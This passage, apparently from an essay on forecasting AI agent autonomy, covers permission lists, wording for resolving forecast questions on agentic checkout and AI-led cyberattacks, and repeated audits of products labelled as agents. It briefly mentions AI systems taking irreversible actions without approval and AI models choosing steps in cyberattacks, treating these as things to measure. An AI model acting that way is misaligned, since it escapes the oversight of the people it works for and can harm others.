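Some measures don't depend on the label. Usage logs can show how often people turn on automatic approval, or how many irreversible actions an AI system took without approval. Another measure is a "permission list" of the actions an AI system may take without human intervention. According to a question on Mantic, the idea comes from Chan and colleagues' *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes tracking such lists inside AI companies. If a company's list grew from "run tests" to "run tests, delete files and spend up to £500", its AI would have gained autonomy whatever the company called it.

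A permission list is better evidence than a company's description of its own product, but it doesn't show which of the permitted actions a system actually takes. The Mantic question is whether a leading AI company will publicly trust an AI with a $10 million computing project, which is harder to check than a permission list. Companies choose which of these decisions to announce and may prefer the impressive ones.

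Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to grade because nobody has to decide whether a system is an agent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts with results on five benchmarks related to AI research and finds the median forecast mostly accurate, though these benchmarks measure capability rather than autonomy.

Forecasters can also use label-free measures to detect when an old correction no longer holds. If the number of products sold as agents stays flat while the number of unapproved actions rises sharply, then either people are using the same agents more or the products sold under that label have changed. Either change is a good reason for a new audit.

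### Wording that a new name can't satisfy

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from "agentic checkout". Its rules count only purchases "completed by an agent" and exclude sales that AI merely influenced, so a retailer can't reach the threshold by counting customers who only asked a chatbot for gift ideas. The report notes that retailers have every incentive to blur this distinction.

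The rule still has a gap. OpenAI's Instant Checkout lets people buy a product inside ChatGPT, and a retailer could call this agentic checkout even if the shopper chose the item and pressed "buy", though Forrester would not. A tighter version would be: "Will a retailer with online sales above $1 billion report that software placed more than 5% of its orders in any quarter of 2027 without a person confirming the individual order?" It would also have to require that an AI model chose the product or the seller, because otherwise automatic subscription renewals would count.

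The same approach would fix the AI condition in the RAND question. The rules could require a published technical investigation that identifies steps an AI model chose during the attack, instead of accepting the term "AI-enabled". Such evidence arrives late, as it did after the Hugging Face break-in, or not at all. A question that requires it should stay open for several months after the last qualifying attack, and its rules should specify what happens if nobody publishes an investigation. If the answer defaults to No, forecasters have to allow for attacks that happened but that nobody could prove.

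Concrete wording doesn't guarantee a usable result. The Metaculus question *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025) named a specific act and a list of AI interfaces, and it attracted about 1,300 forecasters, but Metaculus annulled it 20 days after it opened.

State of AI Report predicts that an "AI-led cyberattack" will steal a leading laboratory's model in the coming year. It would be unclear whether an attack counted as "AI-led" if people approved each important step, as they did in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported. The report also predicts that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. The label "AI agents" causes little difficulty in this forecast, because the card companies will have to define the term when they write the rule.

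### Products that grow into their labels

The most serious objection to these corrections is that the products keep improving. A chatbot that a company misleadingly sold as an agent in 2025 may now have a much better model and new tools under the same name. A forecaster who distrusts the label would then miss the growth in autonomy, which is probably a more dangerous mistake than believing inflated labels.

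An outdated discount can cause large errors. Suppose a 2025 audit found that 40% of products sold as agents were real agents, and that the share has since risen to 70%. Of 5,000 such products today, 3,500 are real agents, but a forecaster who still uses the 40% figure would count only 2,000. If the real agents cause 350 incidents a year, the forecaster would also overestimate the annual incident rate as 17.5 per 100 agents instead of 10.

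There is good evidence that AI agents have improved fast enough to make a discount for inflated labels from 2025 out of date. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that agentic coding had progressed faster over the previous three to five months than its forecasters expected. Two of them shortened their estimates of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. At the new rates, the horizon would grow six- to eightfold in a year instead of 4.5-fold, and METR's November update points to an even faster rise. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers can't rely on models fitted to past losses because these will always lag behind what agents can now do, and the same objection applies to a discount from 2025.

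Better models don't automatically make autonomy labels accurate. A company can put a stronger model into a product that still stops for approval at every step, and most of the evidence for growing autonomy comes from programming. Better software raises the share of labeled products that are actually autonomous, but the label also keeps spreading to new products, which lowers that share. Forecasters can only find the net effect by checking the products.

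Forecasters can keep their corrections current by repeating the audit. If precision rises steadily from 40% to 70% in a year, a six-month-old audit is 15 points out of date. Auditing about 40 labelled products each time would give an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% with the same probability would take about 360 products per audit, which is a reason to agree in advance on the smallest change worth detecting.

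Each audit should include some products from the previous one and some new ones. The repeated products show whether existing software has become more autonomous, and the additions show whether new sellers are using the label more loosely. The definition has to stay the same across audits. Gartner's apparent standard for an agent dropped between June and August 2025, and an auditor who made the same change would record a sudden improvement in products that had not changed. Coders' standards can also drift without their noticing as they get used to more capable software. To catch this, the auditor can mix some of the previous year's records, with the dates removed, into the new batch and check whether the coders classify them the same way.
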